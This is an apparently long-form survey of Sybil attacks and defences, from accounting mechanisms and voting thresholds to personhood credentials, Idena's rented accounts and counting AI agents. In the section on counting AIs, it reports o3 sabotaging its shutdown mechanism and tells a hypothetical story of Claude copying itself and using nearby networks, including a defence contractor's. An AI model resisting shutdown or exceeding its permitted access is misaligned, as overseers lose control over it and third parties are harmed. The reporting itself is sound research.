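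In some systems, a high reputation is most useful on a single account, while in others every account with a good score can benefit. For example, members of a file-sharing network prefer to upload files to those who have contributed. Ana's 3 units of trust can then give ten fake accounts a score of 3 each, and each can ask for files.

In *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, Seuken and Parkes (2011) define an accounting mechanism as a rule that scores members by the work they have done minus the work they have received. They give two further reasons why results about reputation don't carry over to these mechanisms. A report that Ben worked for Carla counts in Ben's favour and against Carla, and a good score is temporary because receiving work uses it up.

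They call an attack strongly beneficial if repeating it brings in unlimited work for each unit of work the attacker puts in, and weakly beneficial if the ratio has a limit. Their theorem states that a strongly beneficial attack always exists if the mechanism meets four conditions:

- Accounts with no dealings don't affect anyone else's score.
- Scores don't depend on names, except that each member measures trust from their own position.
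- In at least one situation, a single good report from someone you know raises a stranger above the default score.
- Nobody gains by making false reports about their own dealings.

The proof starts with Ian, who has received work from Ana. Carl, a stranger to Ian, works for Ana, and she reports it. By the third condition, her report raises Carl's score, and the proof assumes that the score rises enough for Ian to serve him. Ana then creates a fake identity and makes the same report about it. Neither Carl nor the fake had any link to Ian before Ana's reports, so the fake's score must rise just as much. By the fourth condition, making the report doesn't hurt Ana. When the fake has used up its score, she creates another.

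Seuken and Parkes offer a partial defence, a mechanism that recomputes each score with every possible group of up to K accounts removed and keeps the lowest result. An attacker with K or fewer fakes gains little, because one of the recalculations leaves out all of them. With 100 accounts and K = 2, each score takes 5,051 calculations. The mechanism also ignores a newcomer until more than K members have reported on her, and Seuken and Parkes note that if members meet at random, reports from that many members on the same person quickly become rare as K grows.

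*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) argues that the 2011 proof ignores the work the attack requires. Ana had to work for Ian before he believed her, and once that work is counted, a single fake identity gives her only a limited return. Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction when Stannat and colleagues wrote to them.

They had already changed their definition in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014) to include the attacker's initial work in the cost. To prove the impossibility result under the new definition, they needed a stronger assumption, called strong transitive trust. It assumes that a member who has done a fixed amount of work can vouch for any number of newcomers, and each of them will receive work. Ana can then replace the newcomers with fakes. Stannat and colleagues reach a similar result by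 assuming that vouching for one more account never lowers the scores of those already vouched for.

| | Attacker's cost | Power of vouching | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seuken and Parkes, 2011 | Leaves out the work that first earned her trust | One report can raise one stranger's score | Nobody gains by lying about their own dealings |
| Seuken and Parkes, 2014 | Includes that work | One member can get any number of strangers served | The same, including later effects |
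| Stannat and colleagues, 2021 | Includes that work | Further reports never lower earlier strangers' scores | A separate mechanism keeps honest members' reports truthful |

The corrected theorems therefore don't rule out vouching. They rule out vouching that the voucher can repeat without using anything up.

Seuken and Parkes also designed a mechanism in which vouching is used up. Each unit of work that Ian does for someone on Ana's word reduces his trust in her word by one unit. If Ana has done 10 units of work for him, her fakes can collect up to 10. Her own score stays the same, so she can then collect 10 more herself, getting nearly 20 units of work in return for 10. This attack is only weakly beneficial, but they prove that every mechanism with even this weaker form of vouching allows such an attack if it also meets their conditions on names, unconnected accounts and false reports.

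Lowering Ana's own score whenever somebody she vouched for receives work would remove this remaining gain. But honest members would then also lose by reporting who helped them, which gives them a reason not to report it. Credit networks deliberately accept this drawback. A member who vouches for someone promises to pay for what that person consumes, so a member who vouches for their own fake identity has to pay for whatever it consumes. Such networks need people who already trust each other enough to take that risk, whereas Seuken and Parkes study systems where nobody does at the start.

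Stannat and colleagues list conditions that are enough to prevent strongly beneficial attacks, as measured by scores. The main ones are that the fakes a member vouches for directly can't score more in total than one of them would alone, and that the scores along a chain of fakes have a finite sum. They note that many methods based on random walks, such as PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, have these properties.

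I think the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A finite return could still be a thousand units for each unit of work, and honest newcomers also lose when they have to share a limited amount of trust. A bound on scores may not limit the work an attacker can get. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that PageRank scores can never exceed 1, yet an attacker with one fake can still extract unlimited work, because members may keep serving a high-scoring account. They therefore need to assume that limited scores imply limited work.

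### Counting the links between real and fake accounts

Social-graph defences try to limit how many fake identities a network accepts. SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky, Gibbons and Flaxman introduced in 2006, uses a network of friendships. An attacker can create any number of fakes and link them to each other, but must persuade a real person to form each link between a fake and an honest member. The method assumes that there are few of these attack links.

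Each member fixes a rule that assigns every incoming link its own outgoing link. These rules determine in advance a route of w steps from any account, and two routes that take the same link in the same direction stay together from then on. A member accepts a stranger if their routes cross. In a well-connected network of n honest members, w must be roughly √n log n to make a crossing very likely.

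A fake's route must pass through an attack link to reach an honest member's route. For each of their links, members keep a list of the accounts whose routes arrive through it, with one place for each distance up to w. An attack link can fill at most w places, so g attack links get at most about g × w fakes accepted, however many Ana creates. In simulations with a million members, w was about 2,000, so ten attack links would let in at most about 20,000 fakes. SybilLimit, a 2008 successor, reduced the number of fakes accepted per attack link by a factor of about 200 in experiments of that size.

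These bounds depend on honest members forming one well-connected region with few links to the fakes, and later tests cast doubt on both parts:

- Mohaisen, Yun and Kim (2010), in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, found that random walks spread through real social networks much more slowly than the designers had assumed. Routes then have to be longer, which lets in more fakes, or some honest members fail the test.
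- Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-based Sybil Defenses*, found that several of these methods in effect look for the community around the trusted account. They can reject honest people in other communities, and an attacker does better by making links close to the trusted account.
- Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. Most of the links these accounts had were to real users, who had accepted their friend requests, and the fakes rarely formed a separate region.

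The graph can still help choose which accounts to inspect. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) tested a related method, SybilRank, on the Spanish social network Tuenti. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected because of user reports. Tuenti's staff checked the accounts before acting, but a voting system that relied on the bound would have no such check.

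### Voting with a known share of fakes

Conitzer's theorem assumes that one voter can cast unlimited ballots. If the organiser can bound the share of fake ballots, a rule can count support again. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon protect the status quo by requiring a larger majority for change. If at most a share σ of the ballots are fake, a proposal passes only if its share of all ballots exceeds

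1/2 + σ/2.

Suppose a community has 900 real members, and ten attack links each let in ten fakes. Everyone votes, so σ is 10% and a proposal needs more than 550 of the 1,000 ballots. If a proposal passes with the support of all 100 fakes, more than 450 of its supporters are real, a majority of the 900 real members. Fakes therefore can't impose a change that most real voters don't want, a property Shahaf and colleagues call Sybil safety.

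The fakes can also oppose a change. The 900 real members then need more than 550 votes among themselves, which is about 61% of them. In general, the required share of real voters is (1 + σ)/(2(1 − σ)):

| Share of ballots that may be fake | Share of all ballots needed for change | Share of real voters needed if every fake opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
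| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% |

When the share reaches a third, the fakes can block a change that every real voter supports.

The rule gives the same result as adding σn imaginary ballots for the status quo to the n ballots cast and then taking a simple majority. The target rule needs n − 1 such ballots, but a bound on fake identities lets the organiser add fewer. When the vote is on a number such as a tax rate, the organiser can place the imaginary ballots at the current rate and choose the median of all the ballots.

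The bound must apply to the ballots cast, not the membership list. If only half of the 900 real members vote but all 100 fakes do, fakes cast 18% of the ballots, and a safe threshold rises to about 59%. The organiser must also estimate σ from evidence such as tests on social graphs. If the estimate is too low, fakes can push a change through. If it is too high, the rule blocks changes that a majority of real voters want.

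### Rewards for bringing others in

Organisers sometimes pay people to recruit others, which also rewards them for inventing recruits. In 2009, a team from MIT won a contest to find ten red weather balloons across the United States by paying $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had invited the finder, $500 to that person's inviter, and so on. A finder could invite a false account, report the balloon under the false name and collect $3,000 instead of $2,000. Her real inviter would then receive $500 instead of $1,000.

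Diffusion auctions apply the same idea to sales. The seller knows only a few buyers and rewards them for telling others about the sale, who might outbid them. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a buyer can exploit the best-known design. In its example, a buyer who would otherwise earn nothing creates a fake account that bids 0.9. This raises the winner's payment from 0.1 to 0.9 and gives the buyer a referral reward of 0.8.

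Earlier researchers had proved that any Sybil-proof auction of this kind that uses no randomness and never costs the seller money can perform arbitrarily badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the winner at random. Suppose the seller knows only the first of four buyers, each buyer knows only the next, and they value the item at 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, in that order. Each buyer after the first wins with a probability equal to how much her bid exceeds the highest bid before her. The third therefore wins 20% of the time and the last 60%. The first wins the remaining 20% of the time, and the second never wins.

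A later buyer who wins pays the average of her own bid and the highest bid before her, and the first buyer receives the money as a reward. The winner's expected value for the item is 0.72. Earlier designs would give the item to the first buyer, who values it at 0.2.

The last buyer gains nothing by splitting into two accounts that bid 0.7 and 1. Each account wins 30% of the time, and the first pays 0.55 when it wins while the second pays 0.85. Her total chance of winning is still 60%, and her expected payment is still 0.42.

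For other networks, the auctioneer arranges the buyers in a random line that depends only on who knows whom. The auction remains Sybil-proof if false accounts can't improve their owner's place in the line. The first buyer also pays a fee that depends on the bids the auction would have attracted without her, so the seller can earn revenue. When the network is already a single line, the fee and the seller's revenue are both zero.

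The auction also needs an upper limit on values, which the example sets at 1. If the highest value is v, the winner's expected value is at least v²/2. When v is 0.1, this is only 5% of the best possible result, so the guarantee is weak if the seller sets the limit far too high.

### Reviews of AI agents on a public registry

ERC-8004, a standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, provides a public registry for AI agents that buy and sell services. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of the agent's owner or operators. An owner can get around this restriction by opening another account.

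Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. To look for Sybils, they traced which account had first sent each reviewer money, since a new account usually needs some to pay transaction fees. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source.

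| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding is only indirect evidence, and Xiong and colleagues treat the groups as candidates. A company that pays its customers' first fees could link reviewers who don't know each other, and a careful cheat could fund each account from a different source.

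The larger groups' behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote nearly 22,000 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of the ratings were scores of 70. On Base, a single operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards.

Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's average score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

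The registry's summary function takes a plain average, and the standard puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought the average to zero. A cap at 100 would help only a little, because an agent with ten ratings that average 80 could reach 90 with ten more ratings of 100, which would cost less than three cents on Base.

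The designers of ERC-8004 knew that a plain average over all reviewers invites Sybil attacks. Users of the summary function must therefore choose a starting point by listing the reviewers to count. The designers expected other systems to emerge that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these don't exist yet. An agent meeting a stranger therefore has no basis for choosing the list.

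They recommend tying each rating to a payment or a completed task, since at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of either. That would stop people from rating agents they have never dealt with, but an owner could still pay her own agent from a second account and lose only the fees. They also recommend limiting the combined influence of accounts funded from the same source, which would work until cheats learned to fund their accounts from different sources.

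## Credentials that allow each human one account

Ratings and funding trails give only indirect evidence about who owns an account. A certifying agency of the kind Douceur proposed could settle the question by issuing one identity per person, but it might then be able to track everything people do under those identities. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe a design that keeps the limit of one per person without allowing people to be tracked. They hope to prevent abuses like the one in 2017, when bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a United States government consultation on internet regulation.

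A personhood credential is a digital certificate in which an organisation vouches that the holder is a real person who has not enrolled with it before. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, and take no position on whether future AI systems might deserve the status. Their design relies on AI being unable to pass as a human in the physical world or to break modern cryptography.

### From enrolment to a second account

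Suppose Ana wants to join an online forum that allows one account per person. In one version of the design, she goes through three steps:

1. She shows an issuer evidence that she is a real person, such as a passport. Her phone creates a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key, which the issuer adds to a list. The issuer records that someone has enrolled with this passport, but not which key she received.
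2. When she joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list. The forum learns that she is on the list, but not which entry is hers.
3. Her phone also computes a tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier, from her private key and the forum's name. The forum stores the tag and refuses a second account if the same tag arrives again.

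The third step works because the function that produces the tag always gives the same output for the same input and is practically impossible to reverse. Ana gets the same tag every time she approaches the forum, but the forum can't work out her key from it. At an online shop the input includes a different name, so the tag looks unrelated. Even by comparing records, the forum and the shop can't tell that they share a customer. The issuer can't tell either, because it doesn't have her private key. The proof must also show that the tag came from a key on the list, or Ana could make up a new tag for each account. Digital cash systems use the same idea to stop people from spending a coin twice.

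A forum that suspends Ana can keep her tag on a blocklist without learning her name. It can also allow each person a few accounts. For example, if the phone includes a number from 1 to 3 in the calculation, Ana gets three tags that nobody can link to each other.

If Ana loses her phone, the issuer may cancel her old key and give her a new one, which changes all her tags. She could then open a second account at every service, or return to one that had suspended her. The forum can deal with the second account by periodically asking every member for a fresh proof, but it can't recognise a suspended member who has a new key. Credentials that expire cause the same problem if the replacement has a new key. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that an issuer that replaces credentials too readily weakens its own limit of one credential per person.

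### Why they want several issuers

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to a single worldwide one. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, so each person could obtain a few credentials but not hundreds. A single issuer could exclude people, and anyone who distrusted its methods would have no alternative.

One-account credentials limit the advantage of false names but do not remove it if a person can get them from several issuers. Suppose the organiser who divides 12 units among Ana and two others accepts credentials from three issuers. If only Ana enrols with all three, she collects 7.2 units, as she did with three free accounts. If all three people do, each again receives 4. The gain therefore goes to whoever is best at collecting credentials. That may be tolerable on a forum, where three accounts do far less damage than a hundred, but it is serious in an election.

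A service can reduce the overlap between issuers by accepting ones that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used it with another issuer.

### Ways to tell whether someone has enrolled before

The cryptography prevents Ana from using one credential twice, but it can't tell whether the issuer gave her two. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging an enrolment system by what an attacker must pay for a second, third or hundredth approved key. Ideally the first would be free and the rest would be infinitely expensive. The main methods fall short of this in different ways:

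| Method | Who is left out | Who must be trusted | How to get a second credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| State documents | People without papers, including many refugees | The state | Forge a document or obtain one under another name |
| Iris scans | People who refuse a scan or can't reach a scanner | The scanner's maker and operators | Fool or tamper with a scanner |
| Simultaneous gatherings | People who can't attend at the set time | The organisers at every location | Bribe an organiser or send somebody else |
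| Social vouching | People with few contacts in the network | The first members and everyone they admit | Join a second circle that doesn't know the first |

State documents are the most familiar basis for these credentials, but about 850 million people have no official identification. Protection against duplicate accounts also depends on the document, since a passport is much harder to obtain twice than a library card. AI can now produce convincing fake photographs of documents, so an issuer has to read a signed chip in the document or see the document in person. A government could also refuse credentials to dissidents or issue them to invented citizens. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) argues that most digital identity systems rely on institutions such as national ID offices for their legitimacy, and so leave open who verifies those institutions.

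Nearly everyone has a usable iris, so iris scans leave out fewer people in principle. But error rates can differ between demographic groups, and nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Users also can't easily check a scanner for hidden flaws. The company behind World ID, a personhood system based on iris scans, has published the designs of its scanner, the Orb, but according to its white paper, it expects that determined attackers may fool or compromise some of the devices.

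Live gatherings, sometimes called pseudonym parties, rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. People meet in many locations at the same time, the doors close, and each person receives one credential on the way out. No one has to show a document or give a fingerprint, but everyone has to attend again when the credentials expire.

Vouching shows fairly well that a person exists, but not that she hasn't already enrolled, because separate groups of friends may each vouch for her. Adler and colleagues suggest adding biometric checks, though people who chose vouching to avoid biometrics may object.

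People without a credential could lose access to services that require one. Adler and colleagues suggest keeping credentials optional for basic services. This wouldn't remove the pressure to enrol, since they also expect that readers may discount what unverified people write.

### Real people under someone else's control

An attacker who can't fake a person can hire real people to obtain accounts. The best evidence of how this works comes from Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of the rewards.

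Idena held an online version of a live gathering instead of checking documents or biometrics. Everyone took a test at the same time every one to three weeks, with two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of pictures that formed a story in one order but not in another. A few people could pass the test for two accounts within the time limit, but hardly anyone could do it for three.

Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) audited Idena up to May 2022 in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its currency, but their findings are unflattering. They conclude that the puzzles kept bots out for the whole period, but groups of accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same time, which suggested that one person held each group's private keys. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted paying more than 500 people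 in local currency to take the tests or find others to take them. Some operators used altered software that hid the keys from the people taking the tests.

The business was very profitable. The median reward was $14 per round for about 15 minutes of work. The median hourly wage was about $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another large operator was based. An operator who paid ten times the Russian wage for those 15 minutes would have spent $5.45 and kept more than half of the reward.

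By May 2022, 23 operators, less than 0.6% of the independent participants, controlled at least 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

There is strong evidence that operators held the keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts and found signs of this in every one. Whether the account holders understood what they had given up is harder to show, since an informed person might also hand over a key to save trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that most didn't understand, because they found almost no advertising by operators and no complaints from customers. One operator released a video showing children at work, though it is unclear whether they were paid or thought they were playing a game. Even if every holder had understood and agreed,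 a few operators would still have controlled a large part of a system that was meant to be equal.

Idena's hired participants were in the same position as Ana's neighbour Dan, who registers and passes on his share for a small fee. Every account had a different human behind it, so even a perfect test of uniqueness would have passed them all. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that an organiser who wants to stop this has to deal with collusion, not just fake accounts.

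Equal division in a large group is safe only if an extra identity costs about as much as an honest share. Renting Idena identities was profitable because each one cost an operator little more than a local wage, far below the $14 share. If the holders had known what their accounts were worth and could have collected the reward easily, they would have demanded nearly all of it, leaving operators little profit. But many holders probably didn't know, and an operator could run the software for hundreds of accounts more cheaply per account than a holder could for one.

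Votes are even more exposed to buying. One vote in a large election is worth almost nothing to its holder, so even well-informed people may sell theirs cheaply to a buyer who could decide the result with thousands of votes. Adler and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to part with their only credential, but that depends on how much else they use it for.

### Defences against renting

Idena's designers anticipated that people would sell their accounts outright. They locked 20% of each account's rewards, and withdrawing this money closed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could withdraw the money immediately after the sale, which gave buyers a reason not to buy. Operators avoided this problem by continuing to pay the original account holder.

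In December 2020 the designers began adding watermarks to the puzzles, partly to alert hired participants, but the pools kept growing. In March 2021 they let people assign their accounts openly to a pool without giving up their keys. Each pool received one vote, however many accounts it had.

This limited the pools' voting power. By May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held about 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes, while people on their own held 27% of the accounts and 89% of the votes. But the change also made pooling cheaper, because an operator with 100 accounts could now run one machine instead of 100. Less than a year earlier, people on their own had held 62% of the accounts.

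Idena then began to base rewards partly on how much currency each account had locked up, with rewards growing more slowly than the amount. Like the square-root rule for miners, this favours splitting locked currency among several accounts, so controlling other people's accounts would still be worthwhile.

A common proposal is to check credential holders repeatedly. Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people for *Personhood Credentials*, and participants suggested regular biometric checks and credentials that expire. These measures would stop a thief, or a buyer who never sees the original holder again, but not an employer whose workers return for each check, as workers on Idena did every few weeks.

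Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026) propose in *Human Challenge Oracle* that each account solve a new task within seconds in every period. If a person can solve at most three tasks per period, 300 accounts need at least 100 people. An attacker can still hire those people, but must pay them every period instead of paying once. This deters the attack only if the wages exceed what the accounts earn.

Their proof also treats the contribution of software as negligible, which I think is too optimistic when accounts are free. If a program solves only 1% of the tasks and an attacker registers 100,000 accounts, about 1,000 pass in each period without human help. Maleki and colleagues state that they assume a gap between human and machine ability, and that designers will have to replace tasks as AI improves. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a program that already passes every challenge in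 a widely used version of Google's test with no more attempts than a person needs.

In 2005, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed another defence for elections, in which voters can give a buyer or bully a fake credential that looks real. The system accepts ballots cast with it but secretly leaves them out of the count. The method doesn't protect rewards, because a buyer can test a credential by trying to collect the money. It also requires voters to control their own credentials, and many of Idena's participants didn't.

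### The European identity wallet

European Union law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds identity data signed by the state, and each set of data must be unique within that state. Porcelli, an independent researcher, argues that the wallet is a better basis for proof of personhood than a private system because the state has already enrolled people. The European Commission stated in a discussion paper that proof of holding such data would be enough to indicate that a user is human, as long as a limit prevents people from reusing it.

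The wallet provides uniqueness within each state but not the privacy that Adler and colleagues require. If Ana presents her signed data directly to two sites, the sites can tell that it is the same data. From 24 December 2026, each site that wants to request the data must also register.

Porcelli proposes a way to avoid both problems. One registered issuer checks Ana's wallet and gives her a limited number of tokens for each period, and she uses one whenever a site asks for proof that she is human. The issuer uses a blind signature, which lets it sign a token without seeing it, so it can't recognise the token later. With five tokens, Ana can appear on a site as at most five visitors in that period.

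Tokens hide more than tags do. A site can't tell that a visitor has come back, so it can't keep out somebody it has suspended. The limit also depends on the wallet restricting Ana to one pseudonym with the issuer, which wallets can't yet do. Without that restriction, she could collect tokens under several pseudonyms. Porcelli describes a better version in which the wallet proves that she is human and produces a separate pseudonym for each site, but it has not been built. In late October 2026, two months before the deadline, the planned wallet could therefore support a check that some person is behind a visitor, but not yet a strict limit of one account per person.

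A narrower European scheme for age checks already works along similar lines. A provider checks a user's age once and issues single-use attestations, which sites can accept without registering. In April 2026 the Commission urged member states to make it available by the end of the year. Porcelli contrasts this with the American states that require age checks, where one company serves more than 60% of the sites that verify visitors and often asks for face photographs, identity documents and the name of the site.

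### World ID and agents that act for people

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest private attempt at one credential per person. The company scans people's irises and issues a World ID, which uses zero-knowledge proofs and separate tags much like those in Ana's case. By its own count, it has verified about 18 million people. Proof of Humanity, which relies on vouching, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

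Regulators in several countries investigated World's collection of biometric data, and some restricted it, saying it broke local law. By 2024 some of these restrictions had been lifted. Porcelli objects that a single private operator controls enrolment and that the whole system rests on a biometric. Adler and colleagues are also concerned about systems tied to a cryptocurrency, as World is, because the issuer then has a financial relationship with the people it certifies. Three of them worked at OpenAI at the time, and they thanked an employee of the company that developed World ID for his help, but they state that their paper doesn't endorse World ID.

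On 17 March 2026, World announced AgentKit, a set of tools that lets a verified person delegate a World ID to AI agents (ForkLog, 2026). According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, which is based on a press release, the tools work with x402, a payment system for AI agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare. An agent that pays for a service can also prove that a real person is behind it without revealing who.

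The company argues that payments alone can't limit abuse, since one person could run thousands of agents that each pay a small fee. MEXC reports a spokesperson's claim that with the company's product, a platform could link all those agents to the same verified human and set limits per person, such as one free trial or a fixed number of bookings a day.

This works for things a service can count. If a restaurant allows two bookings per person per day, Ana gets two whether she sends one agent or fifty, because they all carry her tag. The limit is harder to set for activity such as posting comments, where an agent can use a single account day and night. A dating site could forbid delegation, but Adler and colleagues note that the site would have trouble detecting it and might have to rely on clues such as an account being active around the clock.

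Delegation also makes renting harder to detect. In Idena, the main clue was that one operator controlled many people's accounts. If 10,000 people let a company's agent vote for them, the company's software casts 10,000 votes, each backed by a different consenting human. Unless the company declares the arrangement, the organiser can't distinguish it from 10,000 hired participants. Porcelli's design deliberately admits any program that a person vouches for, within that person's limit, and guarantees only that the person exists.

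A limit per person can therefore still ration bookings or free trials when agents make the requests, but 10,000 votes cast under such a limit may not reflect 10,000 separate judgments. An organiser could give each declared pool one vote, as Idena did, but the company could then keep its votes by not declaring the pool or by splitting its customers among many small ones.

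## Proving that a digital mind is registered only once

A World ID or a European identity wallet can show that a human is behind an AI agent, but that doesn't help an institution whose members are digital minds. The institution needs to know that each mind holds only one membership, and to check this, someone must first decide what counts as one mind.

### What to count

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home network has been using nearby connections, including a defence contractor's. The records contain the name of a version of Claude that nobody claims, and some of the AI agents no longer exist.

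The householder can't say how many AI agents took part, because the answer depends on the unit:

- **Weights.** All eighteen Claudes started as identical copies, so they count as one. Every other customer's agent that runs on the same weights is part of that one too.
- **Running instances.** There are eighteen Claudes, and anyone can add another by starting a new process.
- **Conversations.** Each exchange with its own instructions and memory counts separately. A conversation may also pass through chips on several continents, so it doesn't correspond to any one machine.
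- **Stable bundles of goals.** Instances count as one agent if they act on a single coherent set of beliefs and desires, whatever they run on.

These units can give very different totals. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that a single configured agent may run as thousands of processes at once.

*How to Count AIs* argues for counting bundles of goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it sets back that agent's goals. Suppose the police always blame the same one of two identical twins, whichever is guilty. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, she can break the law freely. If both twins are content whenever either gets what she wants, punishing one still achieves little, and the law should treat them as one agent.

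By this test, exact copies of a model may be one agent or several, depending on what they want. Copies that want their user to be helped, no matter who does it, can act as one agent, but copies that each want to be the one who helps are separate agents, even though their weights are identical.

The article cites experiments by Palisade Research that tested whether AI models would prevent their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. The article suggests that some models may care about their copies. This is weak evidence, because such a dramatic warning could change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

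The article also raises doubts about its own test. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights. An agent may also change gradually as its developer updates the weights and its users add instructions, and psychological continuity doesn't determine when it becomes a different agent.

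The proposed solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, owned by publicly named humans and run by AIs. It could hold property and be sued, and an action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since any other could spend the company's money on its own projects. Companies that shared control with the wrong AIs would eventually run out of money. The article predicts that the surviving companies would match coherent bundles of goals, so the law could count companies instead of looking inside minds.

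This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and the article says it covers copies only if they stay inside the same company. The scheme also suits assigning liability better than deciding membership. The article deliberately leaves aside whether AIs are conscious or matter morally, so the scheme would count a thousand minds with separate interests as one if they worked for one company.

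### Why checks designed for humans fail

Otsuka and colleagues attribute the difference between human and AI identity to the body. A person has one body, which remains recognisable through sleep, conversation and changes of job. An AI agent has weights, instructions, credentials and tools, but people can change any of these, and none belongs to that agent alone.

The usual checks that a human has registered only once all depend on the body in some way. A digital mind has no iris to scan. Its copies could attend simultaneous gatherings in every location, and each would have its own time and attention for a timed test. Friends who vouch for a digital mind would also recognise its copy, which remembers them equally well.

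A check on a human also remains valid for longer. A human who is one person today will still be one person next year, but a digital mind could be copied a minute after the issuer checks it.

A digital mind can't use a secret to prove that it is registered only once. Everything it could use to prove who it is, including its memories, passwords and cryptographic keys, is data. If someone copies all of it, the original and the copy can answer the same questions and produce the same signatures. A valid signature therefore can't show that there is only one signer, only that the signer is the registered mind, descends from it, or obtained its key in some other way.

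Comparing the weights themselves doesn't work well either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of each agent's model, a short code computed from the file, to detect when someone secretly replaces the model behind an existing account. Exact copies have the same fingerprint, but so do unrelated agents that run on the same public model. A registry that rejected repeated fingerprints would admit one of these agents and turn away the rest. A cheat could also get a different fingerprint by slightly altering a single weight.

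### Four methods and one test

Suppose Ana, a digital mind, is a registered member of an institution. She copies her weights and memories to a computer elsewhere and starts the copy. The copy can try to act under Ana's key, or it can get a new key and apply for membership as a stranger. Four methods might stop it:

| Method | What it proves | If the copy uses Ana's key | If the copy registers with a new key |
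|---|---|---|---|
| An owner signs for each mind | Who answers for the account | The two share one account | Accepted if another owner signs |
| A secure chip holds the key | Which chip signed | Fails unless the chip's protection fails | Accepted with a second chip |
| A ledger accepts one action per key in each period | That the key acted only once | The two compete for one action | Accepted |
| The key determines the weights | That the registered network acted | The two compete for one action | Rejected by the same registry |

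### An owner who answers for the mind

The simplest method is to require a human or a company to register each mind. *How to Count AIs* calls this thin identity and compares it to banks' checks on their customers. Thin identity is meant to show who can be held responsible when an agent causes harm. In Ramil and colleagues' framework, a human owner signs an authorisation that limits what an agent may do and for how long.

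This becomes difficult when agents start other agents. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received, so that no sub-agent can do something the human never allowed. Otsuka and colleagues find that no standard in use can check a chain of several grants of authority.

Even a perfect chain doesn't solve the problem of copies. Ana's copy can find a second owner, who registers it and accepts responsibility for it. Both entries are accurate, because each owner is responsible for one agent, but neither shows that the two agents were the same mind a week earlier.

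An institution that allows one mind per owner is counting owners, so it needs the same credentials as a system that gives each human one account, and it has the same problem with people renting theirs out. Companies can also be owners, and *How to Count AIs* notes that people already hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. Requiring an owner does make duplicates harder to create, since the article estimates that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing an identity or setting up a company.

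Without such a limit, the number of accounts is very weak evidence of the number of minds. Security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 each. Neither total gives the number of minds, because one owner may run 88 quite different agents, while two owners may run copies of the same one.

### A key that never leaves its chip

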